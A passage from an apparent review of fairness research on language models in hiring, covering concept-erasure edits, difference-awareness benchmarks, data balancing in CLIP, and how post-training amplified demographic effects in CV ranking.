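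A model that makes equal decisions on one prompt may not do so on others. In a hiring task, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found internal signals that influence hiring and differ between groups even when the decisions show no direct difference. An edit can also change a model's output without hiding the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that after a common edit pushed Llama-2-7B's word choices towards the other gender, a new classifier could still recover the original gender 99% of the time. That edit adds a fixed amount, whereas Karvonen and Marks's method moves everyone to a midpoint, so the result is a reason to test their method for leakage but doesn't show that it fails.

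An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't change the model's activations, so it would depend on the developer to edit them.

### Tasks that require noticing a difference

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not women. A model that treated the sexes identically would get this wrong. Their benchmark has 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and separates questions of fact from questions of value and from mere associations. Tests of ten models showed that difference awareness is distinct from other kinds of fairness and that existing methods for reducing bias may reduce it.

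*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on treating everyone alike when they have to identify a difference and decide what it implies at the same time. Prompting them to do this in two steps significantly improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. If this is right, some of their failures come from how people ask the question rather than from missing knowledge.

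In hiring, the objection matters most for disability. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers, which can mean treating them differently. A model whose output did not depend on disability might rank applicants fairly but fail to identify one who needs a different form of interview. An employer could reduce this conflict by using an edited model to rank CVs and an unedited one to arrange accommodation.

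### Balancing data at this scale

Developers can still rebalance very large datasets if they can detect groups automatically. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues did so in *CLIP the Bias* (2024) for models that learn to match images with captions. Their algorithm, M4, adjusts how often each group appears and how often it appears with something else, such as an occupation. Balancing tended to improve image classification but could make it harder to find the right caption for an image. Balancing did little harm when they used a better model and filtered data. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, rose from 77% to 77.5%, and success at finding captions rose from 86% to 87%.

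For language models, post-training data are a more manageable target. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models with their versions before post-training, and found that post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. Part of this increase has little to do with demographics, because the models barely responded to anything in a CV before post-training, and the weight they gave to qualifications also became three to five times as large. Disability therefore mattered less relative to qualifications after post-training than before.

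To explain why disabled candidates fared worst, the researchers examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with fully open training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The differences were larger among examples with arguments for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender.

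This fits the pattern of gaps, but the researchers didn't retrain the model on a different mix, so we don't know whether the mix caused the gaps. Even if it did, balancing the mix might not produce equal treatment. Race and gender had more coverage, and the models favoured Black and female candidates, so giving disability the same coverage could turn the penalty for disabled candidates into an advantage. Because Olmo 3's data are open, other researchers could test this by changing the mix and repeating the post-training.
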